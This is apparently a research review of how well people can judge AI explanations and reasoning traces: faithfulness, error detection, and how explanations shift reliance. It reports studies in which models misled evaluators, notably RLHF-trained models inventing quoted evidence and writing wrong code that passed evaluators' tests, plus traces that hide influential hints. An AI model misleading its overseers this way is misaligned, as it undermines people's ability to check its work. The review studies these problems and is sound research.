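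An explanation can match a program's verdicts and still name the wrong factors, because factors can be correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a simple case. Suppose each defendant has two scores, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. The program uses x₂, which is forbidden, and answers "yes" whenever x₂ ≥ 0. According to the explanation, it answers "yes" whenever x₁ ≥ 0. The two agree on every defendant, so comparing their verdicts can't reveal that the explanation names the wrong score. Real factors are less perfectly correlated, but postcode, for example, can be strongly correlated with race.

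Developers can create the same risk without meaning to mislead anyone. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the factors behind each recommendation. Three medical experts reviewed these lists, and engineers used their comments to add constraints to the software that wrote the lists. Both groups repeated this until the experts agreed the explanations fitted medical common sense.

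The constraints changed the explanations but not the model that chose the doses. When that model follows good medical practice, the constraints may make its explanations more accurate by removing errors. But if it relied on something medically strange, they could remove that factor from the explanation. Experts rated the final explanations as more correct than the original ones, but they judged them against medical knowledge, which is a test of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

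Patients may still benefit from such a system, since junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with its help. Senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, although both groups became more confident. But the lists are much less useful for checking whether the model has learned a dangerous shortcut.

### How much the text can reveal

Levy and colleagues argue that reasoning traces have a similar limit because of the way models produce them. After adding each token, or short piece of text, a model starts its next round of computation with only the text so far. They compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory is wiped every ten seconds and you can add only one word each time. You would write down whatever you needed to continue, but you might do several sums in your head and record only the result, or use abbreviations that only you understood. Someone who read the board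 afterwards could easily misunderstand what you had done.

They give a mathematical example, the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number can be calculated from the earlier ones by multiplying them in pairs, first with last, and adding the results:

42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

A program that works this way needs the earlier numbers and writes them down as it goes. But the list does not show how the program got from one number to the next. A different formula uses only the previous number, and gets from 14 to 42 by multiplying by 18/6. Two programs using these different methods would leave identical lists. A third program might add 10 to every number it wrote and subtract 10 when reading it back, so the written numbers would not be the values it used in its calculations.

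Levy and colleagues go further and state as a general fact that traces are not faithful explanations. The evidence doesn't support such a broad claim, since models often acknowledge the hints that change their answers. Text that helps a model continue can also accurately describe what the model is doing, and Levy and colleagues themselves treat whether language can do both as an open question. Their argument does show that a reader can't establish that a trace is faithful from the text alone.

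This limits what training can do. Suppose two models explain 36 + 59 in exactly the same words, but only one of them carried the 1. A reviewer who sees only the words has no basis for telling the two explanations apart, so over many such pairs the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) is 0. A course could change the reviewer's response bias (c), but it could not raise d′ for these pairs.

Faithful and unfaithful explanations usually differ, and how well readers can tell them apart in practice depends on how much. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* offers some evidence from a related task, picking out the steps in a trace that changed the likely answer. The text can be very little help in this task. In one trace, two sentences in which the model suspected an error looked almost interchangeable, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

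The readers in this study were language models, and the researchers trained some of them on traces in which the important steps were already marked. The human participants never had this kind of practice with correction. Only about 2% of all steps were important, so random picks would rarely find one. When the final answer was wrong, 55% to 60% of the few steps that the trained models ranked as most important really were important. When the answer was right, only 8% to 16% were, although a reader with perfect information could have reached about 72%.

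The trained models may have done better on wrong answers partly because the important step was often just the one that stated the answer, which is easy to find. Larger models did little better than smaller ones after training, which suggests that the text did not contain the information they were missing. People might still find clues that these models missed, and the traces came from small models whose writing may be unusually hard to interpret. But the trained models had far more marked examples than any course could offer a person, and they still missed most of what mattered in correct answers.

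Reviewers can do better if they have more than the explanation's text. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students question the bail program, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one said they would trust it.

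## Whether readers can find false steps and invented facts

People should be better at judging whether an explanation is sound than whether it is faithful, because they can see its steps and facts but not the model's computation. In the easiest tests, they are much better.

### One error in four steps

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual questions in six formats. They kept the 27 of 140 questions that it answered correctly in every format, and planted errors in the traces for nine of them. Each altered trace contained one error, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the question or an earlier step. Fifty university students each saw one question in all six formats, some with an error and some without. For each trace, they chose the faulty step, "No error" or "I cannot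 determine".

| Format | Flagged traces with an error | Located the error | Flagged correct traces | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 91.7% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 11 students |
| Plan first, then solution | 95.8% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 13 students |
| Series of sub-questions | 92.3% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 11 students |
| General template, then solution | 96.3% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 7 students |

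The other two formats, a direct answer and a vote among several attempts, fell between these on all three measures of checking.

The figures for locating the error exclude students who missed it or could not name a step. For plain text, 21 of the 22 students who named a step were right. Including the two who noticed nothing, 21 of 24 (88%) located the error, compared with 12 of 24 (50%) for plan-first text. Students noticed that something was wrong about equally often in both formats (d′ is about 2.8 for plain text and 2.6 for plan-first text), but they were less able to say where the error was in plan-first text. One possible reason is that a plan-first trace mentions the same quantity in both the plan and the solution, so the error could seem to belong to either.

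The difference in false alarms is much less certain, because it is only five of 26 students versus two of 26. The preference for plan-first text is also slight. Students who found the right step often could not say what was wrong with it. They picked the right kind of error in 43 of 109 cases across all six formats, and in none of the 12 cases with plan-first text.

Several things made this task easy. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, so a guess had about one chance in four of finding the faulty step. The students knew they were looking for an error, and more than 40% of the traces had one. They also saw the same question worked out six times, and if two versions gave different figures for the same quantity, at least one had to be wrong. A reviewer at work usually sees one version, which may run to several pages, and has no particular reason to expect a mistake.

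Students did worse in a somewhat harder test. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 students ten solutions to school maths problems, each four to seven steps long. Nine of the ten contained an error, each of a different kind. Students who read ordinary text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and located the error 66.1% of the time. Others saw the same steps as a diagram, with lines from each number to the results that depended on it. They judged 85.6% correctly and located 85.2% of the errors. Anyone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, so the accuracy figures mostly reflect errors that students missed. (The paper gives an identical test statistic for accuracy, location and time, which is presumably a copying mistake, but its separate comparisons between formats also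 favour the diagram.)

Plain text was the best format in Lim and colleagues' study and the worst in Zhou and colleagues'. Lim and colleagues changed what the model wrote, so readers of the structured formats had to read plans and templates as well as the solution. Zhou and colleagues kept the steps and changed how they were displayed. They put the question beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour and, in two of their three new formats, showed one step at a time. Extra text seems to get in the way, while a layout that makes it easy to compare each step with the question seems to help.

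### Missing steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested explanations of moral judgements, where, unlike in school maths, readers may disagree with the conclusion however good the reasoning is. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was clean. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or invented a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. They asked the workers whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error".

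| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | d′ against clean reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 1.4 |

All these values of d′ are far below the 2.8 for plain text in Lim and colleagues' study. Both studies asked directly about errors, so asking people to look for errors is not enough to produce very high scores. Each of Park and colleagues' participants saw only one explanation and had nothing to compare it with. Their views on the verdict may also have affected their answers, since those who agreed with it reported fewer errors, but finding an error may instead have led some participants to disagree with the verdict. Participants who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as those who had read reasoning without errors.

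Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail, but to notice a missing step they have to think of it first. Some participants who reported no error may have judged reasonably, because people often leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention, and a removed step could look like one of those. The result still matters because omissions are also the most common fault in practice. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify explanations from six models, it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of them. A trace that fails to mention a planted hint also has an omission, which is even harder to notice because the argument can be complete without the hint.

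Park and colleagues also gave the altered reasoning to AI models and varied the instructions. When asked a general question about errors, the models found 31% of the omissions. When given a list of error types to look for, they found 79%. They wrongly flagged 20% of the clean explanations in both cases. When told to look specifically for omissions, they found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the clean explanations. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.3 with the general question, 1.6 with the list and 1.3 with the omissions instruction, which also made the models much more inclined to reject explanations. People may not respond as the models did, and the human participants saw only the general question, but a list of common faults would be easy to try with them.

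The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% of those in neutral wording, and 40.5% of those with phrases such as "without doubt". Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. That may be right, but these averages are too low to cover only flawed explanations, so they must include clean ones. Confident wording could have made participants less willing to report errors in any explanation, which would change c but not d′. The drop was largest for omissions, which is some evidence that participants did miss more errors.

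### Too little time to check

The evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had everything they needed to check an explanation except the time. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model by rewarding answers people approve of, usually with a second model that predicts their approval. The researchers wanted to know whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

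The study used two tasks. In one, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people 15 minutes to read. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments. They judged output from small models before and after the training, without knowing which was which.

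| Task | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong output accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Long text, reward based on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Long text, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after the training, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the texts both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

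Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. On a question about funding for open-access journals, it supported its answer with passages formatted as quotations and full of economic figures, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It was also less likely to switch from defending one answer to defending the other, an inconsistency that had alerted evaluators to the earlier version's errors. In the programming task, the trained version's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the earlier version's typically failed the first.

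Later work cast doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that assigned the rewards did not see the text at all. The model being trained therefore had no way to learn the right answers and could improve its score only by arguing more persuasively. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since human judges often lack the full facts too, but their paper does not mention this.

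Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with general chatbot ratings, using the full texts and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying flat. They did not repeat the programming experiment or the tests with people, and they accept that training on human approval can in principle reward misleading answers. Their criticism seriously challenges the claim that ordinary training has this effect. It does less damage to the finding that evaluators with three minutes to check accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers when a model argued for them fluently. However, the original models were small and are now old, and training on shortened texts may have made them invent more evidence than usual.

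### Explanations that let the reader check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. NP-complete problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution can take a very long time but checking one is fast.

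How much the drawing helps depends on the claim. A valid route proves that there is a way through, but a route that hits a wall does not rule out another. If the AI says one of three exits is the nearest, a route to that exit alone helps little, because the person still has to find the routes to the other two.

On this view, people don't need a faithful explanation to make a single decision. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is enough to verify the answer, 95, but the more accurate heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' study did not let clinicians verify a diagnosis.

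Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. All five results with explanations that allowed verification showed this gain. Of the other 24, 21 showed none. In the remaining three, the pair did better, but so did pairs in which the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence level, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this pattern. When readers had no means of verifying a solution, reasoning traces made them more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right.

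This evidence is weaker than it looks when explanations are neatly divided into verifiable and unverifiable. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations were verifiable, and they had no independent measure of verifiability. They put one study of written arguments about long documents in the unverifiable group and a similar one with interactive explanations in the verifiable group. That may well be correct, but it means that the type of task does not determine whether an explanation can be verified. Wen and colleagues' evaluators might have been able to verify the answers if they had been given an hour for each text.

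Fok and Weld also acknowledge exceptions. An explanation can expose a fatal flaw without verifying anything. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust it, although the highlight does not show whether the patient has cancer. In a few studies, clues like this were enough for people and AI together to outperform either alone. Fok and Weld expect such cases to be rare, partly because an AI often goes wrong for reasons that sound sensible.

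They also point out that a reader who finds a false step still has to work out the answer, because the one given may be right anyway. The pupil who crossed out the sixes in 16/64 correctly got 1/4.

### Knowing enough to check

Even the maze requires a person to know that a route can't go through walls, and most explanations require much more knowledge. Experts have an advantage, but part of it comes from habits they developed with human writers. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), experienced mathematicians get a first impression of a proof from its "smell" before they check the steps. This works because people who lack mathematical intuition also tend to make superficial mistakes. A language model can write a polished proof around a false step, so the smell is probably less reliable there, and the expert has to go through the steps.

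Experts do catch specific errors when they have something to compare the text with. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often corrected names, doses of medicines and details of tests in AI-drafted notes. Clinicians who saw the patient can check the notes against their own memory and the patient's record. But a list of corrections can't show how many errors they missed.

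Invented references should be among the easiest false facts to find, since a short search will usually show whether a paper exists. In 2026, peer reviewers for the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs a leading conference on language technology, caught many references to papers that did not exist, and the organizers rejected those submissions. In final checks, the organizers still found such references in more than 100 already accepted papers. The reviewers had the expertise and means to find these too, but a paper can list dozens of references, and an invented one may look like the others until someone searches for it.

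## How explanations change what people accept

Readers can find many planted errors when asked to look for them. But people who use AI at work usually have to decide whether to act on an answer, and a good-sounding explanation may persuade them before they check any of it.

Koch's (2026) review of research on AI and how people judge their own ability, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes a likely mechanism. Readers treat length and fluency as signs of expertise, and they find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or only read a fluent one. If that is right, explanations should make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Response bias (c) would shift towards accepting, while discrimination (d′) would stay the same. To test this, researchers need to compare answers with and without explanations, because people may follow an AI even when it gives no reasons.

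### The effect of the answer alone

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also consult an AI model instructed to answer briefly. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so the model was nearly always wrong.

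In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The fourth experiment, which reminded people of the payments before every question, gave these results:

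| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under this payment rule, answering makes sense only when a person is more than 50% likely to be right. On these averages, people with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents. The payments made people consult the AI a little less (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and overrule it more. But even with the payments, people who had the AI said "I don't know" far less often than people who had neither the AI nor the payments. The results were similar in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

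The AI also made people much more confident. In the third experiment, average confidence without payments was 30 out of 100 for people on their own and 76 for people with the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants couldn't have known that, and someone who has found AI reliable on other subjects might reasonably expect the same about films. The fall in right answers, from 28% to 11%, is stronger evidence, because some people must have given up an answer that they would have got right. Since almost all of the advice was wrong, the experiments can't show whether people would have treated good advice differently.

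Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately by showing them one after the other. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each a grid of patterns with one missing. The students chose an answer alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of explanations on accuracy.

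*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations changed what people believed, though less than bare verdicts did. In the experiment, 589 participants rated statements such as news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is false". Others also saw reasons, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3. Some of the feedback was deceptive, meaning it called a true headline false or a false one true.

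A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the combined effect in both cases.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. False reasons may not be more convincing, though, because someone who already rates a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They had also selected the explanations for quality, so ordinary AI mistakes may be less persuasive.

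### Right and wrong answers, with and without reasons

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The response came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last two columns below apply the earlier formulas to the average rates of agreement.

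| Response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Many participants would have guessed wrong anyway, and a wrong answer from Theta matched their guess.

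Explanations mainly changed response bias, as the mechanism predicts. People agreed more often with both right and wrong answers, and the change in d′ was small enough to be chance. They rated the explanations almost identically as justifications, 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. About two-thirds or more wanted to ask a follow-up question after a bare answer, but only 28% did after an explanation. An explanation can therefore stop people from asking the question that would have exposed an error.

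Longer explanations can increase confidence further. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be right. The researchers then calculated how often a person gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored 75% to 78%. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, most of which people did not get from the explanations.

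In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The shortest stated only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about nine words. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words long. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the longest explanations and 57% with the shortest.

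*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compares more types of explanation. Participants were high-school graduates who judged answers to hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

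| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but accepted wrong answers at the same rate. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw both sides. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this was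 highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. The study therefore supports Fok and Weld's view of unverifiable explanations less well than its conclusion suggests.

The results are also very uncertain. Each type of explanation had only 25 participants, so each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments. The paper reports no significance tests, and the drop in wrong answers accepted with two-sided arguments, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be due to chance. Two-sided arguments are promising, but this study is too small to justify recommending them over traces.

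How helpful participants found an explanation was a poor guide to its faithfulness. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so the argument could not have described the first model's computation. Whether participants found a trace helpful did give some information about the answer. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly, compared with 87% and 56% when they found it helpful.

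### What made people reject wrong answers

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Explanations alone did not do both. Participants opened a link for only about 28% of the wrong answers that came with sources and no explanation. Those checks could still account for the whole 10-point drop if about a third of them led someone to reject an answer they would otherwise have accepted.

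Much of the benefit for wrong answers disappeared when the response also included an explanation. Agreement with wrong answers rose again, to 76.9%, and people opened links for 22% of them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) found a similar pattern in fact-checking. People used the evidence less often when they had a written explanation, although they still turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Readers may feel that a claim has already been checked if it comes with an explanation.

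Sources are useful only if they are real and relevant. Kim and colleagues checked that theirs were, but ordinary users can't assume the same of the sources an AI gives them. Even a good source does not always correct a mistake. In a smaller study, 16 people talked through their decisions while using ChatGPT. They checked sources on 30 occasions and still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer on four of them.

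In the larger experiment, people also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The researchers had not introduced these contradictions on purpose, however, so people may have doubted those three answers for other reasons.

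Danry and colleagues looked at a related feature, logical validity. An explanation is valid if its claims, if true, would guarantee the verdict. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were 0.35 points less effective on the five-point scale when they were invalid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. The researchers suggest teaching people to recognize invalid arguments, which might help with explanations that don't support their conclusions but would not help with valid arguments built on invented facts. For example, if vaccine factories emitted more greenhouse gas than everything else combined, they would be the main cause of climate change, so a reader needs to know about emissions to reject that argument.

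Expressions of doubt in a model's answers can also help readers judge them. Steyvers and colleagues found that phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When they kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, with doubtful wording on low-probability answers, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing responses, and the approach would work in practice only if the model's probabilities were a good guide to its accuracy.

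### When an explanation improves the decision

The first version of Cohen and colleagues' paper claimed that explanations substantially reduce people's ability to recover from an AI's errors. The claim came from an experiment in which 100 students solved ten visual puzzles. One group worked alone, and four groups saw the AI's answers, which were wrong on four of the puzzles. When the AI was wrong, students who also saw a written explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who instead saw the probability the model gave to each option.

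The gap is large, but each group had only 20 students, and the two figures represent 13 and 30 correct answers out of 80. The first version of the paper reported a statistically significant overall difference in recovery, but it gave the same test statistic for accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake. The revised version, which has a new title, says the differences in recovery were not significant. A larger study might still confirm that probabilities help more.

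The measure also mixes two abilities, because to recover from an error, a student had to reject the AI's answer and then pick the right one from the remaining seven. The list of probabilities showed the model's second most probable answer, which may have helped students pick the right one without making them more suspicious.

All four kinds of AI support raised accuracy. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while those who saw only the AI's answer solved 53.5%. Accuracy was 55.0% when the answer came with a heat map, 57.0% with a written explanation and 60.5% with probabilities. The differences among the four kinds of support were not significant. The researchers chose hard puzzles, including some that most people in the earlier experiment got wrong, so AI would probably help less on easier ones. The AI alone would have scored 60%, so students gained little or nothing by adding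 their own judgement.

A third experiment had the opposite result for explanations. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which asks people to analyse short written arguments. The AI was again right on six out of ten questions.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
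| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI's written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

With the AI's explanation, students followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they had not just become more willing to agree. They also did better than the AI alone. Fok and Weld's argument about verification may explain this. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. Explanations of visual puzzles may be harder to check because they describe shapes and positions in words, which the reader has to turn back into a picture.

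Cohen and colleagues point out that the experiments differed in other ways too, including the quality of the explanations. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT questions, because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The results rule out the view that explanations always raise acceptance without improving discrimination, but they don't identify which difference between the tasks mattered.

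### Whether expertise protects

Danry and colleagues found that participants who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Self-reported knowledge is a weak measure, however, since people who overestimate what they know may also be easier to mislead. The researchers found no significant benefit from scoring well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people question their first answer. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by deceptive verdicts, but trust did not significantly change the extra effect of the explanations.

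In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by mentioning the student's effort rather than just saying "good job". GPT-4 gave its own verdicts, with or without written reasons, and was right 80% of the time.

| Group and support | Followed right verdicts | Followed wrong verdicts | d′ | c |
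|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, verdict only | 79.4% | 66.0% | 0.41 | −0.62 |
| Tutors, verdict and reasons | 84.4% | 75.0% | 0.34 | −0.84 |
| Non-tutors, verdict only | 86.6% | 75.5% | 0.42 | −0.90 |
| Non-tutors, verdict and reasons | 88.5% | 79.7% | 0.37 | −1.02 |

The tutors followed fewer wrong verdicts than the non-tutors, but they also rejected more right ones. Like the warned reviewer in the earlier example, they were more skeptical, but their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, calculated from these averages, was almost the same as the non-tutors'. Because the AI was usually right, the tutors were less accurate overall, at 71.2% compared with 74.7% for the non-tutors.

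Written reasons instead increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, with no significant effect on accuracy. The proposed mechanism predicts this pattern, which appeared in people with and without relevant training.

The study is a limited test of expertise because the tutors were no better than the non-tutors at this task without AI. They judged 69.6% of the examples correctly, compared with 71.4% for the non-tutors. Everyone had just completed a short lesson on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. Reviewers who are already better than others at a task would have more to compare an explanation with and might reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones.

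## What happens when people are told to be skeptical

Many chatbots already display a line saying that they can make mistakes. A stronger warning, or a page of text about AI's limits, is easy to add and needs no teacher. It might raise discrimination (d′) by prompting people to check more, or shift only response bias (c), as in the earlier example of the warned reviewer. Researchers have found signs of both, and sometimes no effect. They have mostly measured whether people follow right and wrong answers, so the results don't show whether warned people get better at judging the explanations.

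### More rejection, of right answers too

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave eight maths puzzles from a competition for seventh- and eighth-graders to 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's worked solution, and four of the solutions were wrong. Students could use ChatGPT's answer or choose from four other options.

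Before the puzzles, 17 of the students read a short description of ChatGPT and its strengths. The other 19 read the same description followed by a longer text on how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write prompts and what it gets wrong, with screenshots of real errors. They also read that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is mistaken, and that they should ask for its reasoning and verify facts. They spent about four minutes reading.

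Puppart and Aru did not calculate d′ or c. The last two columns below apply the earlier formulas to their group averages.

| Text | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Strengths, workings and limits | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

The longer text nearly doubled the share of right answers that students rejected, from 19.1% to 36.8%, a statistically significant increase. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell, but not significantly. With so few students, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The drop in d′ could also easily be due to chance, so the study does not show that the text made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though there is no sign that they got better.

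Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made students generally averse to ChatGPT, because that should also have reduced their acceptance of wrong answers. But this acceptance did fall by 7 points, and a sample of 36 is too small to rule out a much larger effect. General suspicion therefore seems a reasonable interpretation of the figures.

There are two other reasons for caution. The comparison group had read only about ChatGPT's strengths, which may have made them more trusting. The researchers also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, but nobody for rushing the shorter one, so the remaining readers of the longer text may have been more diligent.

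Both groups spent about the same time, 1.6 minutes, deciding whether to use each answer. Students who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so they seem to have been more suspicious of answers in general.

Some of the errors should have been easy to spot. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, ChatGPT calculated that one object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. In another puzzle, four people's ages had to be 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's solution gave one of them an age of 6, and 21 students accepted it.

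Students who rejected a wrong answer usually didn't go on to choose the right one. Across both groups, students rejected 69 wrong answers and then chose correctly 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Even justified suspicion therefore has limited benefit for students like these.

The longer text would reduce students' accuracy more if the AI were right more often. Half of ChatGPT's answers in the experiment were wrong, and based on the averages above, the longer text reduced the share of answers that students correctly accepted or rejected from about 63% to 57%. If 90% of the answers had been right and students had behaved the same way, the share would have fallen from 77% to 62%.

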